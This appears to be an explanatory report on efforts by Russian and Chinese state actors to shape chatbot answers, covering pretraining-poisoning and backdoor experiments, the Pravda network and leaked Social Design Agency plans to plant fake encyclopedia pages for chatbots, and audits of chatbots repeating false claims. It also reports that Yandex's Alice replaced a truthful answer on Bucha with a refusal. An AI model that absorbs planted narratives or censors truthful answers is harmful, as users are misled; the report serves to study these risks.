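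The paper's figures also suggest that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, may matter for opinions as well as for triggered faults. The smallest model, at a poison rate of 0.01%, trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its score rose by 9.5 points in pretraining. The 709-million-parameter model, at 0.001%, trained on about 284,000, and its score rose by 11.1 points. The tenfold difference in share mattered little when the amount of poisoned text was similar. This is weak evidence because the two models also differ in size. The unpoisoned models also had almost no preference between the companies, so there was little for the planted texts to overcome.

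Zhang and colleagues had found a more lasting effect in 2024. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens to make the models favor certain products or get simple comparisons wrong. The changes were measurable even after two rounds of post-training, and one model still produced the false statement that Texas is smaller than California.

It is unclear why the two studies disagree. Zhang and colleagues used larger models and different post-training data, and either could be the reason. If it is the post-training data, the same propaganda could change one company's chatbot but not another's.

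Triggered faults may be more persistent than planted preferences. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a triggered fault planted in pretraining survived clean post-training and persisted more strongly in larger models, although the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models generally kept less of the planted preference. The difference may arise because clean post-training examples never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the fault, but they do teach the model how to answer ordinary questions about products.

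### What remains unknown about commercial models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about a twentieth as much text as the larger Olmo 3 model. Frontier AI companies rarely disclose their models' size or training data. The number of documents needed might stay near 250 for frontier models, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

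Outsiders also don't know how much planted text gets past commercial filters. Graf and colleagues tested one openly published set of tools, and a company could catch much more, for example by removing comments from web pages before training. It could also catch less in languages where it has so little text that it must keep most of it.

Post-training is probably the largest unknown. Commercial developers put far more work into it than these researchers did, which should help remove unwanted preferences. But a developer can only correct what its examples cover, and few companies are likely to have written examples about a border dispute in Central Asia. A slanted account of an obscure subject might therefore survive post-training better than a preference for Boeing.

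None of these experiments planted a political narrative that competed with a large amount of contrary reporting. An experiment that trained Meta's Llama 2 on Chinese scripted news comes closer, though Llama 2 is now an old model. The preference tests measured the probabilities models assigned to prepared sentences, and a small change in probability may not change the answer a user receives, especially if the chatbot searches the web first.

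A developer might not notice a successful attack. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor did not significantly lower a Pythia model's scores on standard tests, so the lack of known cases in commercial models is only weak evidence that there are none. Anthropic still thinks defenders have some advantage, because the attacker has to commit to a text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

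The attacker also has trouble measuring success. Even if a later model repeats a government's account with web search turned off, it could have learned the account from state broadcasters, sympathetic foreign commentators, or newspapers that quoted the claim to refute it.

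## Russia's websites written for machines

The Pravda network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels on websites in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat. Viginum counted 193 sites and traced them to TigerWeb, a web design company in Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) identifies the network's first version as crimea-news, a site created before the network expanded into other countries.

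In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a Washington nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone visited the sites, which had no search function and were laid out so badly that people would struggle to use them. The nonprofit inferred that the sites were meant for crawlers that collect text for language models. It also said the network might simply be trying to saturate the web so that people would see the same claims in many places.

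The inference is reasonable, but search engines also use crawlers, so a site with almost no regular readers can still reach people through search results or through a chatbot that runs a search. Bad design also costs less, and a contractor paid by the article has little reason to care who reads the articles.

The articles are less suited to training than their volume makes them seem. A year's articles could make up 0.1% of the larger Olmo 3 model's training data if they were as long as Souly and colleagues' test documents. But they are spread over dozens of languages, and many are copies of text that Russian outlets have already published. Duplicate filters would remove those copies. Translations would be harder to catch, because software that looks for repeated passages does not match a French article to its Russian original.

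### The leaked files

Researchers have to guess the Pravda network's purpose from its websites, but they have internal documents from another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency (SDA). Ilya Gambashidze founded the Moscow firm in 2002. It is behind Doppelgänger, which imitates the websites of real newspapers. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all sanctioned the SDA.

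In spring 2026, journalists obtained a set of the agency's files. The Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform reported on some of them first. In May, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) covered the leak for Delfi Estonia and OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. In June, Baker and Bengani (2026) described 73 files for Bloomberg News in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*. These files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include project plans and screenshots of chats. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, the leak came from a communications platform that Kremlin staff and agency employees shared.

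Most of the files carry no SDA logo. Many also have no clear author, so Laine and colleagues could not always tell whether a plan came from the agency, the presidential administration or somewhere else. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine because the content and style resembled SDA documents that became public in 2024. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who studied the 2024 leak, also had little doubt that they were genuine, according to *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, the Swiss news site Watson's version of an investigation by the German outlet T-Online.

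Bloomberg's own check is better evidence than style, which a forger could imitate. Some screenshots show 42 sites in the software the operators use to manage their websites. Baker and Bengani looked these up in historical records of the Domain Name System, which links site names to servers. All 42 had existed, and almost all had used the same Russian server address, which also appears in the leaked documents. The screenshots therefore almost certainly come from a real operation. The check does not confirm the agency's claims about how much it has published or how many people it has reached.

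The evidence of Kremlin control is strong. The screenshots show the chats as seen by a user called "Kristin Kiler". A leaked spreadsheet assigns that name to Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration whom the EU sanctioned in 2024 for working with the SDA. In the chats, she discusses funding and approvals. In July 2024 she told a colleague that they were waiting for a decision from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. An FBI agent had already testified in 2024 that the SDA worked under the administration's "direction and control".

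Zakharova also had power over the agency's founder, Gambashidze. After the 2024 leak she drew up questions for him, including whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service (translated by gnidaproject in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*). Officials outside her office may also have been involved. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) places Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind the agency's European campaign.

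### Plans, claims and real websites

The most relevant file, "Projects 2026", has a creation date of January 15, 2026. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, published an English translation on his blog, and he warns that the figures are the agency's own and that nobody has verified them. The file lists eight projects, four of which consist mainly of building websites that look like independent sources. The table adds the agency's separate proposal for Armenia and what reporters found.

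| Project | Plan | Agency's claim | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia copy for Germany | Edit 100 articles a month and "train" six AI platforms on them | Servers running, over 200,000 pages | No site identified |
| Wikipedia copy for Armenia | Same monthly targets; 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Servers running, over 50,000 pages | Three matching sites, which their provider suspended on June 9, 2026 |
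| Think tank | Sites in four languages, 230 texts a month in all | English site launched | One English site |
| News site for Armenia | 200 long articles and 200 news items a month | Site launched | Site online in Russia |

**Germany.** The agency calls this project a "self-populating knowledge base". At 100 edited articles a month, its staff would rewrite 1,200 in a year, or 0.6% of the 200,000 pages. The rest would presumably stay unchanged and make the site look like a real encyclopedia. The project relies on hiding a few altered pages among many accurate ones, whereas the Pravda network floods the web, publishing 3,000 times as many articles as the agency's staff would edit.

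The monthly target for "training" the AI platforms is 500, which German media interpret differently. Watson reports that the agency wants to feed about 500 edited articles a month into the platforms, while Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) says the site gains 500 new articles a month. Neither reading fits the translated file well, because the agency plans to edit only 100 articles a month. The file also sets a target of 200 a month for promoting the edited articles in search engines through "behavioral factors", signals such as clicks that promoters can fake. Both targets make more sense as counts of actions than of articles.

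If so, "training" probably does not mean training in the technical sense, because an outside agency cannot run a training process on ChatGPT. But its staff could ask a chatbot questions, point it to the edited pages and rate its answers. Some companies train later models on users' conversations, so this could conceivably affect a future model. The file does not explain the method.

A separate proposal describes the Armenian copy in more detail. It is dated April 14, 2026, less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election. Editors would track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own material there. On one page, they would attribute invented crimes to a leading politician. The agency wanted to host the site in Turkey so that nobody would recognise it as Russian.

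Baker and Bengani found three sites that fit this description. All three were registered in January, shared a server address, and carried Russian-language Wikipedia pages about Armenia. A company registered in Delaware with an office in Turkey hosted one of them. News sites run by SNG-Media, which a leaked brochure describes as working with the SDA, credited images to that site even when the images came from Wikipedia or a commercial photo library. Together, these links make it likely that the SDA built the sites, though none of them proves it alone.

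The sites existed before the April proposal, which suggests that the agency was seeking approval or money for work it had already begun. Their internet provider suspended them two days after the June 7 election. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom the agency had been trying to discredit, won decisively.

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubts that such copies can last. They start with a snapshot of the encyclopedia and go out of date because they have too few editors. Laine and colleagues describe the German version as AI-driven, so the agency may hope that software can replace editors. A copy meant for search engines and chatbots also has less need for a loyal community than one meant to replace Wikipedia.

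**Think tanks.** The English site uses the name World Center for Strategic Studies and lists no authors. One article summarises a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations but adds a conclusion, absent from the original, that Europe faces an economic and political crisis. The domain dates from March 30, 2026, but the agency claims in a file created in January that the English version was already running. Either someone updated the file later or the agency reported the site before it was online, which is another reason to be careful with the agency's figures.

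The leaked documents include cost estimates for other invented institutes. JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* reports an estimate of 5 million roubles a month, about $60,000, for an "Anti-Globalism" institute in Egypt. A centre in Israel would cost 1.5 million roubles a month to run, plus 3 million to distribute its material and pay influencers.

Taking down websites has not stopped the agency so far. The US Justice Department shut many Doppelgänger sites in 2024, and within two years the agency was planning new ones that were harder to recognise.

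### Ruwiki and Wikipedia itself

Russia also has a pro-Kremlin substitute for Wikipedia, Runiversalis, which is open about its origin. It appeared in 2022, as the government tightened censorship after the invasion of Ukraine. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin Wikipedia alternative off to a rough start* (2022) describes member-only pages and restrictive rules on content, and calls the site a wiki in name only.

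Ruwiki, which began in 2023, has done better. Its makers copied the Russian Wikipedia, which anyone may legally reuse, and changed the articles that mattered to the Kremlin. Ruwiki calls the 2022 massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha a "provocation". Its editors also removed material on how Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, recruited prisoners to fight in Ukraine. The site has since added other languages spoken in Russia.

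Foreign developers can easily exclude an openly Russian encyclopedia from training data, so it would be a poor tool for influencing their models. Its obvious purpose is to give people in Russia an approved reference work. It could also supply approved text to Russian AI developers, but nothing in the reporting on the leak shows that its founders intended this.

Pro-Russian material also reaches the real Wikipedia. In *Exposing Pravda*, Châtelet (2025) presents links to Pravda sites as part of an effort to rewrite the encyclopedia and poison AI models. Most of the links DFRLab counted lead to crimea-news. It found 28 in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, both minority languages of Russia, and takes this as a sign that the network also targets people inside the country.

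The links do not show who placed them. An editor looking for a source on an event in Crimea could have found the site through a search engine and cited it in good faith. The network benefits either way, because a Wikipedia reader may trust the source and crawlers find pages by following links.

Counting links also misses subtler changes. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on an earlier study of suspicious Wikipedia edits that had introduced only 16 links to state-sponsored media. When the researchers read the edits, they found many that cast doubt on pro-Western accounts or added Kremlin quotations and press releases. Such edits can cite respectable newspapers throughout. They are also hard to attribute to a state. For example, Frolova's *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data* reports that some people in Estonia suspect a Russian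 operation in a recent dispute over pages about the country, but this is unproven.

### Motive in the agency's own words

"Projects 2026" does not mention future models and gives no reason for "training" AI platforms. T-Online and Deutschlandfunk report that the aim is for chatbots such as ChatGPT to use the false pages when they answer questions in German. That aim would involve current chatbots, as another way of reaching readers alongside search engines. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, interprets the plan similarly. She told Bloomberg that the agency gets into search engines and chatbots by flooding the web with pages that refer to one another.

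The agency also measured its success by audience size, which suggests that it was not targeting training data. It promised daily visitors for the Armenian encyclopedia. In one report, it claimed 86 million views, 10 million of them through 19 paid "project contractors", for a false story that President Zelensky had bought his mother apartments in Dubai. A similar report on a villa that Pashinyan had supposedly bought in France gives 10.6 million views and compares the story's reach with that of the rebuttals. None of the published plans proposes testing chatbots with web search turned off, which a campaign aimed at training data would need to do.

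Both stories came from Storm-1516, an operation that the gnidaproject researchers say coordinates with Zakharova. Since 2025 its operators have mostly used a throwaway website for each story. This suits a rumour that has to spread on social media within days, but it is a bad way to get text into a web archive, because each site soon disappears and few links lead to it.

Other files give broader aims. A plan from May 2023 proposes to deepen divisions among Western elites and encourage protests, and recommends dropping openly pro-Russian messages. The think tank's stated purpose is to establish a lasting presence for Russia-friendly narratives among European experts. One leaked message does connect the work to the balance of power. Its author argues that the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in, the stronger its image as a global power becomes. In this argument, Russia gains power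 by being seen to interfere everywhere, and AI plays no part.

The choice of languages is also evidence against a long-term plan to plant text in training data. Sedova considers smaller languages more exposed than English, because AI companies may have too few specialists to keep planted text out. Yet the agency's larger encyclopedia is in German, and the three Armenian sites that Bloomberg found were in Russian. Those languages make sense for reaching voters in Germany and Russian-speaking Armenians.

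There are two reasons for caution. The agency is a contractor that needs the Kremlin's approval for its budget, so it may have listed "training" AI platforms partly to impress a client. The 73 files, many of them screenshots from one official's account, are also only a small part of what the agency and its supervisors must have written. A fuller specification for the German project could state an aim that the short project list leaves out. The documents published so far indicate that the SDA is trying to influence what people read now, including what they read in chatbots.

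## Whether Russia's efforts have changed what chatbots say

Several groups have asked chatbots about false Russian stories and counted how often the answers repeat them. Their results range from 5% to 33%, mostly because they worded their questions and defined failure differently. Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots that can search the web. Researchers know much less about whether Russian text has changed the models themselves.

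### NewsGuard's audit

The best-known figure comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, using three types of prompt for each story. The first asked neutrally about the story, the second assumed it was true and asked for details, and the third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

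Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard did not publish scores for named chatbots, but Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament, puts the range at 6% to over 50% (Geese (2025), in *Behind the deliberate infection of ChatGPT & Co. with Russian propaganda*). When NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons, although there had been no ban.

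NewsGuard concluded that the Pravda network had "infected" Western AI tools, but its own counts only partly support this. About 151 answers repeated a false story, while 56 linked to a Pravda article carrying such a story, and some of those refuted it. At least 95 of the false answers therefore had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so they may have used Pravda without showing it. But the network only republishes other sources' material, so a chatbot can also pick up the same story from the outlet or Telegram channel where it first appeared.

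### The reply in the Misinformation Review

In October 2025, researchers from Manchester, Bern and London challenged NewsGuard's audit in a journal published by the Harvard Kennedy School. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) objects that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its coding scheme, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and did not distinguish answers that flagged a claim as disinformation from answers that simply repeated it.

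The objection about scoring is partly right. Under NewsGuard's rules, an answer counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", although an outright refutation counts as a debunk. The objection about evasive prompts applies to at most a third of the test. But NewsGuard's headline figure combines all three kinds of prompt, so it does not show how often a neutral question gets a false answer.

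Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, eight times each, half from Manchester and half from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known claims, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and five covered detailed claims that only pro-Kremlin sources had reported, such as that there were 13 American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda sites. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

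Question wording explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which prompts the chatbot to give a reason. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no. Both questions are realistic, and someone who has already heard the rumour might well ask NewsGuard's.

The sample in the second test is also smaller than it looks, because the runs repeated only 52 pairings of 13 questions with four chatbots. All 34 Pravda links came from five of those pairings. Copilot produced 28 of the links and cited Pravda in every run on three questions. A different choice of questions could easily have raised or lowered the 8% figure.

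Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda, so it showed no sign of relying on the network. Copilot usually rejected the claims but still linked to the network's sites. Among the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, only one identified it as a disinformation outlet, and ten presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports".

### Missing sources as an explanation

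Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of these cases to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If a user asks about a fabricated claim so specific that no newspaper has covered it, a search may return only the article that introduced it, and the chatbot then bases its answer on that article. In their test, Pravda links appeared only in answers to questions about obscure claims, not in answers to the three questions about well-known ones.

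The researchers take this as evidence against LLM grooming, because if grooming worked, Pravda would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. That doesn't follow, at least for retrieval. A publisher who floods the web will have the most success where nobody else has written anything, so grooming and data voids predict much the same pattern. The researchers accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a fair point about intent, but it is weaker evidence about effect, since a network that copies everything will fill some gaps by accident.

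McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, also stresses the lack of good sources on some subjects, as the title of her June 2025 article shows (Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*). Both sides therefore think chatbots are weakest where good sources are scarce. They disagree about how often ordinary users ask about such subjects and whether the Pravda network is to blame.

Later evidence favours the missing-sources explanation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest of two of the stories NewsGuard had tested, the Truth Social ban and a video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump (UTS, 2025). ChatGPT and Copilot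 rejected both and linked to fact-checkers. Fact-checkers had covered the stories by then, but the chatbots had also changed, and one person's test of two questions can't show which change explains the result.

If the explanation is right, chatbots are most likely to repeat a false story in its first days, before anyone has refuted it. An audit that uses old, well-refuted stories would then make chatbots look safer than they are during an election or a military crisis.

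### Audits from 2026

Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed the German-language Pravda site and concluded that its articles are meant mainly for chatbots. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the Pravda site had published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023, and about 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. Chatbots cited the network in only two of NDR's 30 queries. With so few queries, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 22%, so NDR's result is consistent with those of both NewsGuard and its critics. The site also seems to have slowed down, averaging about 100 articles a day in June 2026, compared with roughly 730 a day over its three years if the total is right.

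In *GEO for Geopolitics*, the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation poses as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including a claim that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. They wrote prompts about these claims in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

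Carl Miller, who co-wrote the report, puts the total at 3,000 answers in *AI Manipulation* (Miller 2026). In 16.6% of them, the model served the foundation's purposes by endorsing a claim or presenting it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, the model discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions. It rejected or refuted the claims in about 52%.

The 16.6% is hard to compare with earlier figures because it counts answers that were merely even-handed together with those that endorsed the claims. The models tested also differed from the chatbots most people use. OpenAI replied that the GPT-4.1 Mini model in the study had since been retired and had been available only to developers, and Mistral said that its ready-made assistant checks context in ways the raw model does not. These are reasonable objections to any claim about ChatGPT, but they offer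 less reassurance about products that other companies build on the raw models.

A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, makes the more basic objection that the test cannot show whether a model found the foundation's story through a search or reproduced it from training. Miller attributes the result to retrieval, which is likely for many of the answers because they cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. But a link shows only that the model had the page as a source, and the same claim may also have been in its training data.

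Unlike these studies, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) examined whether a person using an ordinary search engine would have done any better than the chatbots. In July 2026, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard tested the six most popular chatbots in the United States on 15 new false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time.

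NPR then compared how often chatbots and search engines failed completely. A chatbot failed if its answer never challenged the story, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's did worst. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, an objection that applies to every audit of this kind.

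NPR left out the prompts that tried to elicit misinformation, and it used different stories and fewer chatbots than NewsGuard did in its 2025 audit. The rise from NewsGuard's 48% refutation rate to NPR's three-quarters therefore doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots have improved.

### Older Russian outlets

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source tied to the Russian state, but only two links in the whole test led to Pravda. State-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian position.

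The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga found the same pattern on a much larger scale. According to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, the centre examined 31,739 answers to questions about the parliamentary elections in Latvia and Sweden. The answers contained 4,531 citations of sources that hostile states own or influence, and 44 of these (1%) were of Pravda. The AI systems cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and Ruwiki far more often than Pravda. Ruwiki therefore reaches foreign voters through retrieval, even though it seemed a poor tool for influencing foreign models.

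The language of the question had a large effect. In the Latvian test, 34.6% of answers in Russian cited at least one hostile source, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. In Sweden, the figure was 20.9% in Russian and no more than 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between languages, but tested only English and four other western European languages. Russian has a large supply of state-controlled text, built up over decades for human readers.

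| Audit | Questions | Answers | False or favourable answers | Links to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Neutral, leading and manipulative | 450 | 33.55% | 56 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Yes or no | 416 | 5% | 34 answers |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | Neutral, biased and manipulative | 300 | Not measured | 2 links |
| NDR, 2026 | Not reported | 30 queries | Not reported | 2 queries |
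| Demos, 2026 | Based on one foundation's claims | 3,000 | 16.6% | Different operation |
| NPR, 2026 | Neutral and leading | 180 | About 25% not fully refuted | Not reported |
| NATO centre | On two elections | 31,739 | Not measured | 44 citations |

These audits show that Russian text reaches chatbots' answers through retrieval, and that some answers repeat false claims from it. They provide much weaker evidence that the Pravda network itself changes the answers. To test that, an auditor would have to ask the same questions with Pravda's sites blocked and see whether the answers changed. The change would probably be small, because most chatbots rarely cite the network and many other sites carry the same stories.

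The NATO study shows that chatbots cited Russian state media, but not that their answers repeated disinformation or swayed voters. Even so, users often can't tell where the information comes from. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text.

Russia has much more influence over a chatbot made by a Russian company. Centrum.cz describes a test in which the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about well-known Russian disinformation. Alice, made by the Russian technology company Yandex, supported the Kremlin's account in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. In one case, it produced a truthful answer about the massacre in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal before the user could read it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions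 correctly. The test was small, but the large gap suggests that control over a developer gives Russia far more influence over a chatbot's answers than publishing websites does.

### How many people see such answers

Auditors choose questions on which they expect chatbots to fail, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that Russia influences at least 500,000 chatbot answers a month in the EU. The researchers started from the share of people in each country who use chatbots for news, used Google searches to estimate how much of that use concerned Ukraine, converted visits into a number of answers, and estimated the share of those answers under Russian influence.

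The estimate is rough because people may ask chatbots about different things than they search for on Google, and because the share of answers under Russian influence depends heavily on what one counts and how people word their questions. That share ranged from 5% to 33% in the audits, and using the highest figure instead of the lowest would make the total more than six times larger.

Website traffic is a more direct measure. The Ukrainian news report *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, from 24 Kanal, cites web analytics showing that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned Russian state and pro-Kremlin sites between October and December 2025. ChatGPT accounted for over 88,000 visits to RT, a tiny part of RT's audience. Claude supplied nearly 10% of referrals to News Pravda, which suggests that chatbots matter more to sites with few readers of their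 own. These figures exclude people who read an answer without clicking a link, and they don't show whether the chatbot endorsed the page or warned against it.

### What the archive shows about training

At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now makes propaganda in Russia, complained that existing AI models had learned from Western media and said, "We need to train it from the Russian perspective." By spreading Russian narratives, he claimed, "we can actually change worldwide AI." NewsGuard presented its audit as confirmation of his promise. But Dougan was talking largely about training, and the audit did not separate what chatbots had learned in training from what they had just looked up.

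Dougan's remarks are the clearest public statement of intent to influence future models. They still fit the view of chatbots as a new mass medium, because he said the aim was to "amplify Russian news". He also promotes his own methods. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as the Social Design Agency may have done in its leaked plans.

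The best evidence on training is the April 2026 audit of Common Crawl by DFRLab. In November 2024, the archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network. A year later, it held about 40,000 from the English-language site, roughly a thousand times as many. One monthly crawl contains about 2 billion items, so even if every one of those articles had been in the same crawl, their share would have been small:

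> 40,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002%

That is one page in 50,000. The true share of any single crawl is probably lower, because the 40,000 had accumulated over many months.

A share of 0.002% may be enough to influence a model. Graf and colleagues used planted text at half that share to shift a model's preference between two companies, though fine-tuning removed most of the effect. Their result may not carry over to the Pravda network, because their text promoted simple preferences, whereas NewsGuard counted 207 separate false claims on the network. Filtering could also raise or lower the network's share, depending on whether it removes the network's pages less or more often than other pages.

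A lack of other sources may also explain any effect Pravda has through training data, since a few dozen of its pages could be most of what exists in English about an invented laboratory in Armenia. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false stories, which is close to the reverse effect.

DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from Pravda. The model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and nearly a year later Common Crawl still held almost nothing from the network. The model reproduced the RT article almost word for word, which shows that Russian state text can get through a large company's filters. It did not reproduce the nearly 10,000 Doppelgänger pages in the archive, so a page's presence there does not guarantee that a model will reproduce it. DFRLab's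 prediction that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" goes well beyond these two results.

### A test that would settle the question

A better test needs a model trained on web pages from 2025 or later, whose developer publishes the filtered training data. Olmo 3's filtered data is public, but its web pages stop at December 2024. With a suitable model, researchers could search the published data for Pravda articles and see how many had survived filtering. They could then give the pretrained model the opening of each surviving article, as DFRLab did, and see whether it completed the text.

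Even if a model repeated a Pravda article word for word, it could have learned those words from the outlet that Pravda copied. To measure the network's effect, researchers would need to train two models on the same data, except with the Pravda pages removed for one of them, and give both the same post-training. They would then switch off web search and ask both models neutral questions about the network's false claims, in English and in languages with less text. If the models gave the same answers, the network's pages would have made no measurable difference to that kind of model.

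A third model, trained without any Russian state media or copies of it, would show whether Russian propaganda affects training at all. Pravda might add nothing while RT, which publishes for people, has a clear effect.

Training three frontier models for this purpose would cost too much, but researchers could use smaller models, or continue training copies of one partly trained model on the different datasets. AI companies could also run a cheaper check on their existing models by comparing answers from before and after 2025 with search switched off. An increase in false answers would justify the more expensive experiment, but it would not prove that Pravda was responsible, because the same stories spread through many other sites that year.

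## Chinese state media in the training data of Western models

Researchers have better evidence that Chinese state media change models through training. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced government text from Chinese newspapers into open training data and looked for its effects in American chatbots. They ran six studies because outsiders cannot inspect commercial models' training data. They concede that none is decisive and that each result could have a more innocent explanation.

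The researchers studied state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. They used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Commercial and party newspapers both printed scripted articles, so a developer who blocked only government websites would miss some of them.

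### State text in an open dataset

The first study searched CulturaX, a cleaned version of Common Crawl text that anyone can download, which includes 189.5 million Chinese documents. Software cut each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared these with the sequences in the state articles:

> similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A and B list how often each five-word sequence occurs in the two documents. The score is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they use the same ones in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant's figure was 94.8%.

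About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Pages with political keywords matched more often, at rates from 3.28% to 23.98%, with the highest rate for pages about plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee.

Most of the matching pages share only passages with the state articles, and many are jumbles of unrelated content. Just 12% came from a known government or news site. The sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. The researchers think the main cause is official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet, often without instruction from the authorities. Foreign newspapers that quote official articles may also account for some matches.

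However, the two collections cover only a small part of what the state influences. When the team searched for text from the Xinhua news agency and the state broadcaster's evening news, even more documents matched.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in the dataset than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares state phrasing found on any website with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state text, which is the fairer comparison, the ratio fell to about 12, still a large difference.

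### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

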